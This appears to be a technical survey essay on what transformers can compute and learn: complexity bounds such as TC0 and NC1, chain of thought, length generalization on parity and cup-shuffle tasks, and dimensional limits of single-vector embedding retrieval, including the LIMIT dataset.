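In these theorems, neither giving each repetition its own weights nor increasing the precision beyond logarithmic adds power. Reaching all of TC0 requires logarithmic precision only for the numbers computed during a pass, so Svete and colleagues conclude that storing just the weights with fewer bits, as many quantized models do, needn't reduce expressivity.

### Can a model learn such a chain?

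Even if some setting of the weights can produce a chain of intermediate steps, training may not find that setting, or may find one that works only for short inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies length generalization, which is whether a model trained on short chains stays correct on longer ones.

Kraus and colleagues use an idealized learner that sees every chain up to some length and selects a simple model that fits them all. According to earlier work, this learner generalizes to longer inputs if a program in C-RASP, a small language for counting, can predict each next token. The program may also use limited information about positions, such as which token came just before. They prove that if such a program writes chains that always end in the right answer to a yes-or-no question, the question is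 in TC0. So with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, written steps don't take this learner beyond TC0, although they increase what a transformer can express.

If TC0 ≠ NC1, this rules out the cup problem. A C-RASP program can compare counts and look a fixed distance back, but it can't fetch a symbol from an arbitrary position, so it can't fetch shuffle k for written token k. The construction needed tiny score differences to do this fetch.

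Parity is in TC0, and a different chain makes it learnable. The model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops as soon as it has written more tokens than there are ones in the input. The last token is the answer. For 1101, it writes even, odd, even, odd. Each step only compares two counts and checks the previous token, so the model never has to find a particular bit.

For harder problems, Kraus and colleagues change the format of the input and the chain. They put a unique label, or signpost, next to each input symbol, and the chain repeats the label whenever it refers to that symbol. The chain also records each change in a memory cell's value instead of the value itself. If a cell starts at 0 and the chain contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the cell now contains 1. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the latest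 one. With an unlimited supply of labels, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the chain is only a constant factor longer than the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

The experiments with these formats used six-layer transformers trained on inputs up to length 30 and tested on inputs up to length 60. For parity, the counting format worked at twice the training length, while the usual running parity failed. For five cups, labels extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding changes of value improved it further. These results come from the best three of seven runs, selected partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse. Working at twice the training length is also a much weaker result than being correct at every length.

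The ceiling is less strict in practice than it sounds. It means that for a problem outside TC0, the learner fails at some test lengths, but it doesn't determine how far these exceed the training lengths. A real model also has a maximum input length, so a finite set of labels is enough. Jiang and colleagues avoid the ceiling with special relative position encodings, but according to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet trained a language model using these encodings.

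The positive guarantees have a similar weakness, since the learner is guaranteed to succeed only once the training inputs are long enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute the required length for C-RASP programs in general. For a restricted version of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential.

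### Embedding models write nothing

Most embedding models run once over the text and output a vector, so they gain nothing from a chain of thought. A 24-layer language model could in principle follow a thousand shuffles by writing down the arrangement after each one, but a 24-layer embedding model has to combine all the shuffles in one pass. If every layer has its own weights, combining the shuffles in pairs takes four layers per round plus five more, so 24 layers are enough for only four rounds, or 16 shuffles. A linear downstream head can't make up for the missing steps, because it only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

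Developers could add padding tokens to an embedding model without adding much running time, and in models with a causal mask this would let later positions process the whole text. But the model would stay in TC0. Looping the layers would let it compute more, as would writing out some reasoning before producing the vector. A few newer embedding models write out reasoning first, but the limits on a single pass apply in full to all the others.

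## Do trained transformers fail where the theorems say they should?

Trained transformers mostly fail much earlier than the theorems require, and often on problems that the theorems allow them to solve. The clearest evidence comes from state-tracking experiments that compare shuffles of five cups with similar problems. A fixed number of layers apparently can't follow five-cup shuffles of every length, but it is enough for the other problems.

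### Four cups are no easier than five

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers to imitate 19 automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another with each symbol it reads. The transformers had 1 to 16 layers, and they had to give the state after every symbol in random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, at some depth, the best of 20 training runs gave more than 99 per cent of the states correctly on new sequences of the same length.

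Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts, because a few layers replace 100 sequential steps. They prove that every automaton has a shortcut with ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n steps. For 100 shuffles that is seven layers, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would use 33. The shortcut needs fewer layers because its weights are chosen for one particular length and each feed-forward network has an extra hidden layer. The layer counts in such constructions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

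There are also constructions with a fixed number of layers for automata that aren't NC1-complete to simulate. The feed-forward networks in these constructions get wider as the input grows, because they have to compute the remainders of larger counts.

If the boundary between TC0 and NC1 determined how hard a problem is in practice, five cups should need more layers than four. At 100 shuffles they didn't:

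| Shuffles | Is a fixed number of layers enough at every length? | Layers at which the best run passed 99% | Median accuracy at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cups, even shuffles only | yes | 10 | 74% |
| Four cups, all shuffles | yes | 13 | 91% |
| Five cups, even shuffles only | only if TC0 = NC1 | 7 | 77% |
| Five cups, all shuffles | only if TC0 = NC1 | 13 | 91% |

An even shuffle is one that an even number of swaps can produce. The 60 even shuffles of five cups are enough to make the problem NC1-complete, yet they took the fewest layers. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't controlled, since a larger group gives the network a more informative label at each step. The inputs also differed, and those for this problem included only three of the 60 shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal used all 60, and their fitted formula gives about 16 layers at this length. The measured layer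 count therefore depends heavily on how the experiment presents the problem.

Training was also erratic. On parity with two layers, the best run reached 99.8 per cent accuracy and the median run 83 per cent. On another automaton, which tracks three independent light switches, the best five-layer network was perfect, but the best 16-layer network got only 81 per cent of the states right. The deeper network's errors came from training, because a 16-layer network can express anything a five-layer one can if its extra layers pass their input along unchanged.

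### Where the shortcuts break

In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained networks on parity with 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be zero or one. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones, even though the strings were no longer than those in training. This is probably because the network counts the ones and then looks up whether that count is odd. Training strings rarely contain only five ones, for example, so the network gets little practice with that count. Errors were indeed more common for counts that were rare in training.

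Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 bits, partly because the network had never encountered some of the position encodings. Shifting all positions by a random amount during training helped, but didn't restore perfect accuracy. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a stored state after each symbol, had perfect accuracy at every length up to 128 bits.

A transformer could match the LSTM if it wrote down the state after each symbol and its attention was weighted towards recent tokens. Without that weighting, writing down the states gave no improvement on longer strings, because the network could still use the same shortcut as before instead of the written states.

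### Three groups of the same size

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They used three groups with exactly 60 elements each, so the number of possible answers was the same:

- the even shuffles of five cups, which are NC1-complete;
- the even shuffles of four cups combined with a five-position dial, where order matters but the problem is in TC0;
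- addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter.

The networks had to output the running result after every element. For each sequence length, the researchers recorded the fewest layers a network needed to get more than 90 per cent of test sequences entirely right.

Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences of five-cup shuffles, as the theorems predict if TC0 ≠ NC1. But they also needed more layers for longer sequences of four cups and a dial. The state-space models S4 and Mamba, which Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove are also limited to TC0, followed the same pattern, often with somewhat fewer layers. A single-layer recurrent network solved all three problems at every length tested.

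The recurrent network's success supports the idea that sequential steps matter, since it takes one step per symbol. The result for four cups and a dial is harder to interpret. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal suggest that either transformers can't express everything in TC0 and this problem is among the exceptions, or a fixed-depth solution may exist but training doesn't find it. The constructions by Liu and colleagues support the second explanation, at least if the feed-forward networks are wide enough. The even shuffles of four cups need only two rounds of counting, and the dial needs one.

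This weakens the five-cup result as evidence for the theorem. The theorem predicts that longer inputs need more layers, but the same need also appeared where the theorem does not predict it.

### How the networks follow the cups

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside trained networks to find out which method they use. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, for three cups and for five, and fine-tuned pretrained language models on 90 per cent of them. Most experiments used Pythia, an open model with 160 million parameters. As in the other studies, the model had to give the arrangement after each shuffle.

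To trace the computation, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence, copied hidden states from the original run into the new one, and checked whether the original answer came back. Copying the states at the opening positions restored the answer only in early layers. The deeper the layer, the more opening positions could be copied without effect, because their information had already moved towards the end of the sequence. The number of these positions grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer combines neighbouring groups of shuffles.

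Some networks worked this way from the start. Others first computed the parity of the total number of swaps (whether it was odd or even), then used a similar pairing method to find the rest of the arrangement. In these networks, some early attention heads attended mostly to the odd shuffles, and a linear classifier could recover the parity from the middle layers. Which method a network learned depended mainly on its architecture and initial weights, but sometimes the order of the training data alone made the difference. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each method.

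Li, Guo and Andreas found no network that followed the cups one shuffle at a time. They also found none that used a fixed number of layers for three cups, although such a solution exists. If networks combine shuffles in pairs even when counting would be enough, they will need more layers for longer sequences in any group where order matters. That would explain the result for four cups and a dial.

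Both methods were accurate up to roughly the training length, and then accuracy fell steeply. Networks that found the parity first generally did worse on longer sequences. Their answers still had the right parity at some lengths where the full arrangement had become unreliable.

### Predicting which tasks carry over

The TC0 bound separates four cups from five, but networks already have trouble with parity and three cups on longer inputs. C-RASP, the small language of counting operations, predicts these failures better. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) note in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* that C-RASP contains no group with more than one element. It therefore excludes parity and every version of the cup problem with at least two cups.

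*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the reason to expect C-RASP to predict length generalization. It analyzes an idealized learner, which Kraus and colleagues later applied to chain of thought. The learner receives the right answers for all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit these answers and accept inputs up to length n, it chooses one that is close to the simplest, meaning one with few layers and heads, low precision, small weights, and little attention between distant positions based on position alone. If the task has a solution that works the same way at every length, the learner is correct up to length n once n is large enough.

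The proof relies on the fact that only finitely many algorithms fall below any given level of complexity. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, so the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long. A task that a C-RASP program can solve has a solution of the kind the proof requires. There is no general proof that the learner fails on tasks outside C-RASP, although Huang and colleagues rule out some of them by counting how much information attention can carry.

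Their experiments covered algorithmic tasks and formal languages. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers generalized to longer inputs on the tasks that C-RASP with limited position information can express, but not on the others. The paper adds that an earlier set of tasks from Zhou and colleagues was entirely in TC0, yet transformers generalized on some and failed on others, in line with what C-RASP can express.

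Other experiments allow further checks:

| Task | In C-RASP? | What happened on longer inputs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | Altabaa and colleagues' small networks carried over from 32 to 256 bits | right |
| Parity | no | accuracy fell sharply beyond the 40 training bits of Liu and colleagues | right |
| Three or five cups | no | accuracy fell steeply soon after the 100 training shuffles of Li, Guo and Andreas | right |
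| Recalling the last value written to a memory cell | no | errors persisted, according to *Born a Transformer* | right |
| ab, abab, ababab, … | yes | Li and Cotterell's best model got 88% of strings right | wrong |

The memory cell is a useful test because its language is star-free, so unique-hard attention can recognize it, and anyone relying on that model would wrongly expect trained transformers to succeed. The failure on ab, abab and so on is less serious than it looks, because the idealized learner is guaranteed to succeed only after training on long enough strings, and Li and Cotterell's limit of 40 symbols may have been too low.

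Yang, Veseli and colleagues found an algorithm that determines, for any regular language, whether C-RASP can recognize it. They illustrate the algorithm with two languages that look almost the same. Strings in the first are built from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the second from ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols performed very differently on the two languages when tested on strings of up to 150.

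Counting explains the difference. With the blocks ab and aabb, a string can begin with abaab or aabba. Both beginnings contain three a's and two b's, and each letter brings the surplus of a's over b's to 0, 1 or 2 the same number of times in both. But another a can follow aabba, while only b can follow abaab. More deeply nested counts can separate this pair, but the same problem recurs with longer strings. With ab and bbaa, every block that takes the surplus down to −1 must also take it down to −2, so a program can determine where in the block it is by comparing how often each has happened.

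So C-RASP predicts well which tasks generalize to longer inputs, but not how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it the most predictive account so far, but notes that real transformers often generalize after training on much shorter strings than the exponential bound suggests. The paper obtains a polynomial bound by measuring the length of strings in compressed form. A thousand repetitions of ab then count as a short string, so the training examples may still be very long when written out.

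### Limits that a model may never reach

Theorems about unlimited length and worst cases may not matter in practice, because a deep model may never receive an input long enough to expose its limit. For example, the shortcut by Liu and colleagues can handle 2²⁴ (about 17 million) shuffles with 24 layers, given enough precision and weights chosen for that length.

Many practical tasks involve far fewer updates. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that tracking a chess board is NC1-complete if the input describes each move only by its start and end squares. Their proof uses twelve moves to swap two pieces, so a long game of 80 moves per player has room for only 13 such swaps, which a network could combine in four rounds. A task's format also affects whether it is NC1-complete. They note that Kim and Schuster's published test of tracking objects through a text isn't NC1-complete, although a slightly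 different version would be.

The objection is right about what the theorems can explain. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) shows how easily one can overlook it. Wei argues that transformers cannot learn to apply grammatical rules correctly at every depth of nesting, because evaluating nested expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC1, while the learner studied by Kraus and colleagues stays within TC0 even with chain of thought. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the argument is valid for unlimited nesting.

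As evidence, Wei cites scores on SLOG, a benchmark of sentences with unfamiliar structures, where transformers reached 40.6 per cent and systems with built-in grammatical knowledge reached 70.8 per cent. But SLOG nests phrases at most 12 deep. For any fixed depth of nesting, some fixed number of layers is enough, so the difference between TC0 and NC1 can't account for these scores.

The same reasoning applies to most of the failures in the experiments, where a solution exists but training didn't find it. Networks fail on parity at 50 or 100 bits, where Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network is always right. They also fail on cups just beyond the training length, where the same architecture would work with other weights. So the finite-length objection shows that the theorems needn't limit deep models at these lengths, but trained models still fail there.

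### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

An experiment can separate the limits of expressivity from the limits of training by varying the number of layers and the input length independently. If even one training run succeeds, the architecture can compute the function on at least most inputs of that length, but if every run fails, the cause could be either the architecture or the training.

The simplest test is to train the same architecture directly on the longer inputs. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 100-bit strings, and the best one got 99.7 per cent of the states right. Eight-layer networks trained on 40-bit strings lost accuracy well before 100 bits. Since an eight-layer network can do much better at that length, the loss came from what the networks learned from the 40-bit strings.

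Changing the labels is another way to isolate the effect of training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on sequences of 100 five-cup shuffles, with some of the correct states hidden. When few states remained visible, the transformers became much less accurate, while the LSTMs were unaffected. The network size, input length and function stayed the same, so a lack of expressivity can't explain the drop in accuracy.

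To find a real depth limit, one would instead fix the input length and add layers. The evidence for a limit is strongest when a theory predicts the number of layers in advance and accuracy jumps at exactly that number, as it did in the experiment on strings of alternating blocks. A jump alone is weaker evidence, because extra layers can also make a solution easier to find. Many runs are also necessary, since a single run at 16 layers with the three light switches could have suggested that transformers cannot solve the problem.

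A control task, a problem of the same size that is in TC0, makes the test more reliable. If the required depth grows with length for five cups but stays constant for the control, that supports the theorem. In the experiments by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, the required depth stayed constant for addition modulo 60 but not for four cups and a dial, which is also in TC0. If addition modulo 60 had been the only control, the results would have looked like clear confirmation of the theorem.

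### Older tests and newer models

In 2022, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested transformers and recurrent networks on tasks from all four levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by difficulty. They concluded that transformers can't recognize even regular languages, the lowest level. Liu and colleagues point out that the study measured performance beyond the training data. Their own transformers also failed on strings longer than those in training, so the 2022 result doesn't conflict with their success at the training length.

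"Faith and Fate", a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, found that language models became less accurate as problems required more reasoning steps. Yuan and colleagues cite it as evidence that errors multiply from step to step. That explanation is plausible for the models of the time, but it concerns how reliably a trained model carries out each step. A model can make such errors even if the same architecture with different weights would make none.

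Newer models still do poorly on some simple tasks when they have to answer immediately. In 2026, Altabaa and colleagues found this in the five pretrained models they tested on the majority task.

Progress has been fast when models can use intermediate steps. In early 2026, Yuan and colleagues cited GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 29.2 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, as a sign of "intrinsic difficulty". By September, models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, as Benjamin Todd reported in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), though his figure isn't specific to that tier. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the limits on a single pass never implied a low score.

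### A measured "horizon"

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) makes the much stronger claim that every transformer has a critical number of reasoning steps beyond which no amount of training improves its accuracy. Guo calculates this number from depth and width alone, and reports values between 19 and 31 for twelve architectures. Guo proposes that the limit exists because each step can move only a limited amount of information through the network. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces of optimal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

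This conflicts with both theorems and experiments if it is meant as a general limit on transformers. The best seven-layer networks trained by Liu and colleagues tracked five cups through 100 even shuffles with an accuracy that rounded to 100 per cent. A fixed-size transformer with logarithmic precision can carry out any polynomial number of steps if it writes them down. The amount of information needn't grow with the number of steps either, since the arrangement of five cups always fits in seven bits. Tasks that require more memory could still have a ceiling, but it would depend on the task as well as the architecture.

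The fine-tuning result shows only that one kind of training didn't help much. Guo's claim covers every training method and every amount of data, so supporting it would require a proof that no setting of the weights works.

Ordinary errors could also produce numbers in this range. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes 23 steps without a mistake in about half of its attempts. Guo reports that accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate would imply. But the error rate may rise as problems become longer than those in the training data, as it does in the experiments on cups and parity.

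Correlations across twelve architectures can't show whether depth sets the horizon, because models with more layers are often also wider and trained on more data. A better test would train networks that differ only in depth, on problems both shorter and longer than the predicted horizon. If the architecture sets the horizon, training directly on the longer problems should not change it, but adding layers should move it by the predicted amount.

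## How much can one fixed-length vector represent?

An embedding model must put its result into a vector of fixed length, however many layers it has. A search system then takes the dot product of the query's vector with each document's vector and returns the documents with the highest scores. This step has its own limits, which apply however the vectors were produced, even if someone chose them by hand.

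### Relevance as a matrix

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) describes a search task as a matrix with one row per query and one column per document. An entry is 1 if the document is relevant to the query and 0 if it isn't. If each query and document vector has d numbers, the matrix of their dot products has rank at most d, which means every row can be made by scaling and adding the same d rows. How small d can be depends on how closely the dot products have to match the zeros and ones.

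Suppose there are five queries and five documents, and query j's only relevant document is document j. The relevance matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each document, has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 5. Dot products between query and document vectors can equal its entries exactly only if the vectors have at least five dimensions. For n queries and n documents matched this way, the vectors need at least n dimensions.

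But a search engine only has to put the right document first. Give document i the vector (i, i²) and query j the vector (2j, −1). The score is then

2ij − i² = j² − (i − j)²

which is highest when i = j. For query 3, the five documents score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Two dimensions are therefore enough for any number of documents. The Turing machine construction finds the right tape cell with the same formula.

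If relevant documents must also score above zero and all others below it, we need a third number. If document i has the vector (i, i², 1) and query j has the vector (2j, −1, ¼ − j²), their score is ¼ − (i − j)², which is positive only when i = j. The smallest dimension that gets every sign right is the sign rank of the matrix, and here it is 3. The sign rank exceeds the dimension needed for ranking by at most one.

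The same idea works for k relevant documents per query. The score above is a polynomial in i that rises above zero only at j, and a polynomial of degree 2k can do this at k places. To retrieve documents 2 and 5 out of six, we can use

−(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 4.5)(t − 5.5)

which is about 2.2 at t = 2 and t = 5 and at most −2.8 at the other four. The document's vector lists the powers of t, and the query's vector lists the coefficients. That takes 2k + 1 numbers, however many documents there are. Alon, Frankl and Rödl published this construction in 1985. For ten relevant documents per query, 21 dimensions are enough for a million documents or a trillion.

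Weller and colleagues originally based their limit on sign rank. Their proof was correct, but the 1985 result shows that the sign rank for retrieving every set of k documents depends only on k, so it gives no limit that grows with the collection. They replaced it with an argument that requires a margin, because the polynomial vectors are useless in practice. Nearly all retrieval models scale their vectors to length one. After this scaling, the 1,000th document in the three-number example scores only 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ above zero, far below the rounding errors of around 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic.

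### What a margin costs

Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n, some query vector gives each document in the set a score at least 2m higher than any document outside it. The number m is the margin. If all vectors have length one, Weller and colleagues prove that

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof shows that the query vectors can't be close together. Take the queries u and u′ for two different sets, a document v that is only in the first set, and a document v′ that is only in the second. Query u scores v at least 2m above v′, and u′ does the opposite, so

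(u − u′) · (v − v′) ≥ 4m

The vectors v and v′ have length one, so they are at most 2 apart, and u and u′ must therefore be at least 2m apart. This means that balls of radius m around the queries don't overlap. They all fit in a ball of radius 1 + m, whose volume is (1 + 1/m)ᵈ times that of each small ball, so there can be at most (1 + 1/m)ᵈ queries.

For a million documents, ten relevant ones and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 51.3, so at least 52 dimensions are necessary. The number of possible sets is astronomical, but only its logarithm matters. Weller and colleagues consider 0.1 typical of real models and calculate the minimum for other cases:

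| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 | – |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Large search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. Weller and colleagues therefore see the right-hand side of the table as a problem for current systems, especially since a trained model will need more dimensions than the minimum.

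Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They prove that if the collection is much larger than k, the largest possible margin in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k). That is 0.16 for ten relevant documents, 0.05 for 100 and 0.016 for 1,000, so a margin of 0.1 is impossible once k exceeds about 25. Using these margins in the formula instead of 0.1 lowers the minimum number of dimensions for a million documents from 425 to about 335 for k = 100, and from 3,296 to about 1,900 for k = 1,000.

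The formula gives only a necessary number of dimensions. The main theorem of Bangachev and colleagues shows that a number proportional to k log n is sufficient to get close to the best margin. For fixed k, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies this number by only 1.5. They also prove that a number much smaller than k log(n/k) is not enough.

The proof starts with vectors in a very high dimension and randomly projects the document vectors into a lower one. A query vector with margin m exists exactly when every average in a certain family has length at least m. These are averages of the document vectors, with the vectors of irrelevant documents reversed. Each is close to an average over only a few documents, so the projection has to preserve the lengths of a limited number of vectors. The dimension it needs grows with the logarithm of that number.

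The theorem describes how the dimension grows, but its constants are too large to use for choosing a dimension in practice. For a million documents and k = 10, they give tens of millions of dimensions, even if we accept half the best margin. The best possible margin is also unknown for most dimensions between 2k + 1 and k log n.

### Optimizing the vectors directly

To find out what is possible in practice, Weller and colleagues left out the language model and adjusted the vectors themselves by gradient descent. They created one vector per document and one query vector for every pair of documents, and trained on the same queries they tested. For each dimension, they added documents until the optimization no longer retrieved every pair correctly. It failed at these sizes:

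| Dimensions | Documents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |
| 512 (extrapolated) | 500,000 |
| 768 (extrapolated) | 1.7 million |
| 1,024 (extrapolated) | 4 million |
| 3,072 (extrapolated) | 107 million |
| 4,096 (extrapolated) | 250 million |

The extrapolated figures come from a cubic curve fitted to dimensions 4 to 45. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent all pairs of documents in a web-scale collection. They argue that if freely chosen vectors fail, a real model will fail too, because it has to derive its vectors from text.

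The optimization can fail even when suitable vectors exist. For pairs, the polynomial construction works in five dimensions at any collection size, but the optimization failed at 14 documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). They used the sigmoid loss, which treats every combination of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question. Close to five dimensions were then enough for all collections they tried, up to 240 documents, and the margins were larger.

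Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, the standard loss for text embeddings, which applies a softmax to each query's scores. In the version that Bangachev and colleagues tested, two relevant documents have to share the softmax weight, so the loss can't reach zero even when retrieval is perfect. Weller and colleagues' printed formula avoids this problem by adding the two weights, but it also allows a very high score for one relevant document to make up for a low score for the other. So the extrapolated limits probably describe one way of training vectors, not what vectors of that size can represent.

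### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built a version of the task in ordinary language, a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents that each list what one person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two people do.

To include as many different pairs of answers as possible, LIMIT uses the same group of 46 people for all its relevant documents. Each query has two relevant documents, and the group has 1,035 possible pairs, just enough for 1,000 queries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a list of things people could like, which was reduced to 1,850 distinct items. Each query is about one item, which appears in both of its relevant documents. Random items fill out all the documents so that each has the same number, just under 50. A small version of LIMIT contains only the 46 relevant documents.

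The table shows recall, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top 2, 20 or 100 results. BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search, and GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which keeps one vector per token.

| Model | Dimensions | Full, top 2 | Full, top 100 | Small, top 2 | Small, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
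| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% | 76.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 | one per word | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |

On the small version, picking documents at random would place 4 per cent of the relevant documents in the top 2 and 43 per cent in the top 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reranker that reads queries and documents together, answered all 1,000 queries on the small version correctly in one go.

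Keyword search does well because the query and the relevant documents share a word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Qwen3. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (Bracher, 2026) reports that adding simple misleading documents to LIMIT also hurt BM25, reducing its recall in the top 2 from 86 to 21 per cent. Generative retrieval, in which a language model predicts which documents are relevant, reached 92 and 99 per cent with two systems on the original dataset, but only 51 per cent on the harder one.

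### Is dimension to blame?

Weller and colleagues present LIMIT as a demonstration of their theorem, and scores do rise with dimension. Promptriever's recall in the top 2 on the small version of LIMIT is 6 per cent when we keep only the first 32 numbers of its vectors, 27 per cent with the first 512, and 54 per cent with all 4,096. But Qwen3's vectors also have 4,096 numbers, and its recall is only 19 per cent, lower than Promptriever's with 512. Cutting a vector short also discards whatever the model stored in the rest, so a model trained at the smaller size might do better.

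A vector with one coordinate for each of the 1,850 items is enough to solve LIMIT. A document's vector has equal positive numbers for the items it mentions and zeros elsewhere, and a query's vector has a single 1 for the item it asks about. After scaling to length one, relevant documents score about 0.14 and all others exactly 0. This works for every item, including those that no test query asks about. Weller and colleagues built a keyword model on the same principle to check the dataset, and it scored 100 per cent. Five of the six single-vector models have more than 1,850 dimensions, so neither dimension nor margin prevents them from solving LIMIT, although a general-purpose model also needs its vector for other kinds of queries.

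Far fewer dimensions can still get most of LIMIT right. When Weller and colleagues trained a model with 32-dimensional embeddings on the test queries themselves, it reached 85.5 per cent recall in the top 2 on the full dataset. They acknowledge that 12 dimensions are enough for the small version when the vectors are optimised directly instead of computed from text, and that the models' failure on it suggests they have other weaknesses.

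The models also do much worse on the full dataset than on the small one, even though their vectors for the queries and the 46 relevant documents are the same in both. Promptriever falls from 54 to 3 per cent because many of the 49,954 added documents score higher than the relevant ones. Its score for "this person likes X" is therefore too imprecise to pick out two people among 50,000.

The low recall might also be caused by a lack of similar training data. Weller and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on about 2,000 queries of the same kind about other items. Recall in the top 10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8 per cent, so familiarity with the format isn't enough, though much larger training sets might still help.

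Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested separately whether good query vectors exist and whether a model can learn to produce them. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and calculated, for each query, a vector that ranks the relevant documents as high as possible. They then fine-tuned the model to produce query vectors from text. On LIMIT, the calculated vectors retrieved every relevant document, even with DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 2,560 dimensions also had perfect recall on the 700 training queries, but only 6.8 per cent on the 300 held-out ones. Every relevant document had appeared in training, so the model had failed to generalize to new queries. A multi-vector model trained on the same queries reached 99.8 per cent on the held-out ones.

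Results on real benchmarks were similar. On BRIGHT, whose difficult questions often share few words with the relevant documents, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model averaged 98 per cent on training queries and 25 per cent on new ones. The calculated vectors reached at least 95 per cent on most of the 20 datasets in the study. The clearest exception was a set of questions about COVID-19, each with nearly 500 relevant documents, where they reached 49 per cent with DistilBERT and 74 per cent with Qwen3. This fits the theory, in which the required dimension grows mainly with the number of relevant documents.

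The calculation uses the right answers and accepts any positive margin, however small, so it shows that good query vectors exist, but not that they would still work after rounding or that a network could produce them from the query. Wikum and colleagues also note that a different fine-tuning method might do better. According to their paper, Wang and colleagues and Archish S and colleagues also found in 2026 that geometry isn't the main difficulty in LIMIT.

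Good query vectors can also be hard to learn even when a small network can compute them. Wikum and colleagues construct a task in which each document has a short binary code, and each bit of the correct document's code is the parity of a hidden subset of the query's keywords. A learner that uses only averages over the training data, as gradient descent does under certain conditions, needs exponentially many averages to do noticeably better than chance. A learner that can use individual examples solves the task quickly with linear algebra. The task is artificial and very different from LIMIT, where each query names a single item. The theorem therefore shows that such an obstacle can exist, but it doesn't explain the scores on LIMIT.

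Other studies still find that dimension matters in trained models. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives formulas that accurately predict retrieval performance from dimension and model size. But an improvement with dimension doesn't prove that the smaller vectors couldn't represent a good solution, because extra dimensions may also make one easier to find, as extra layers can.

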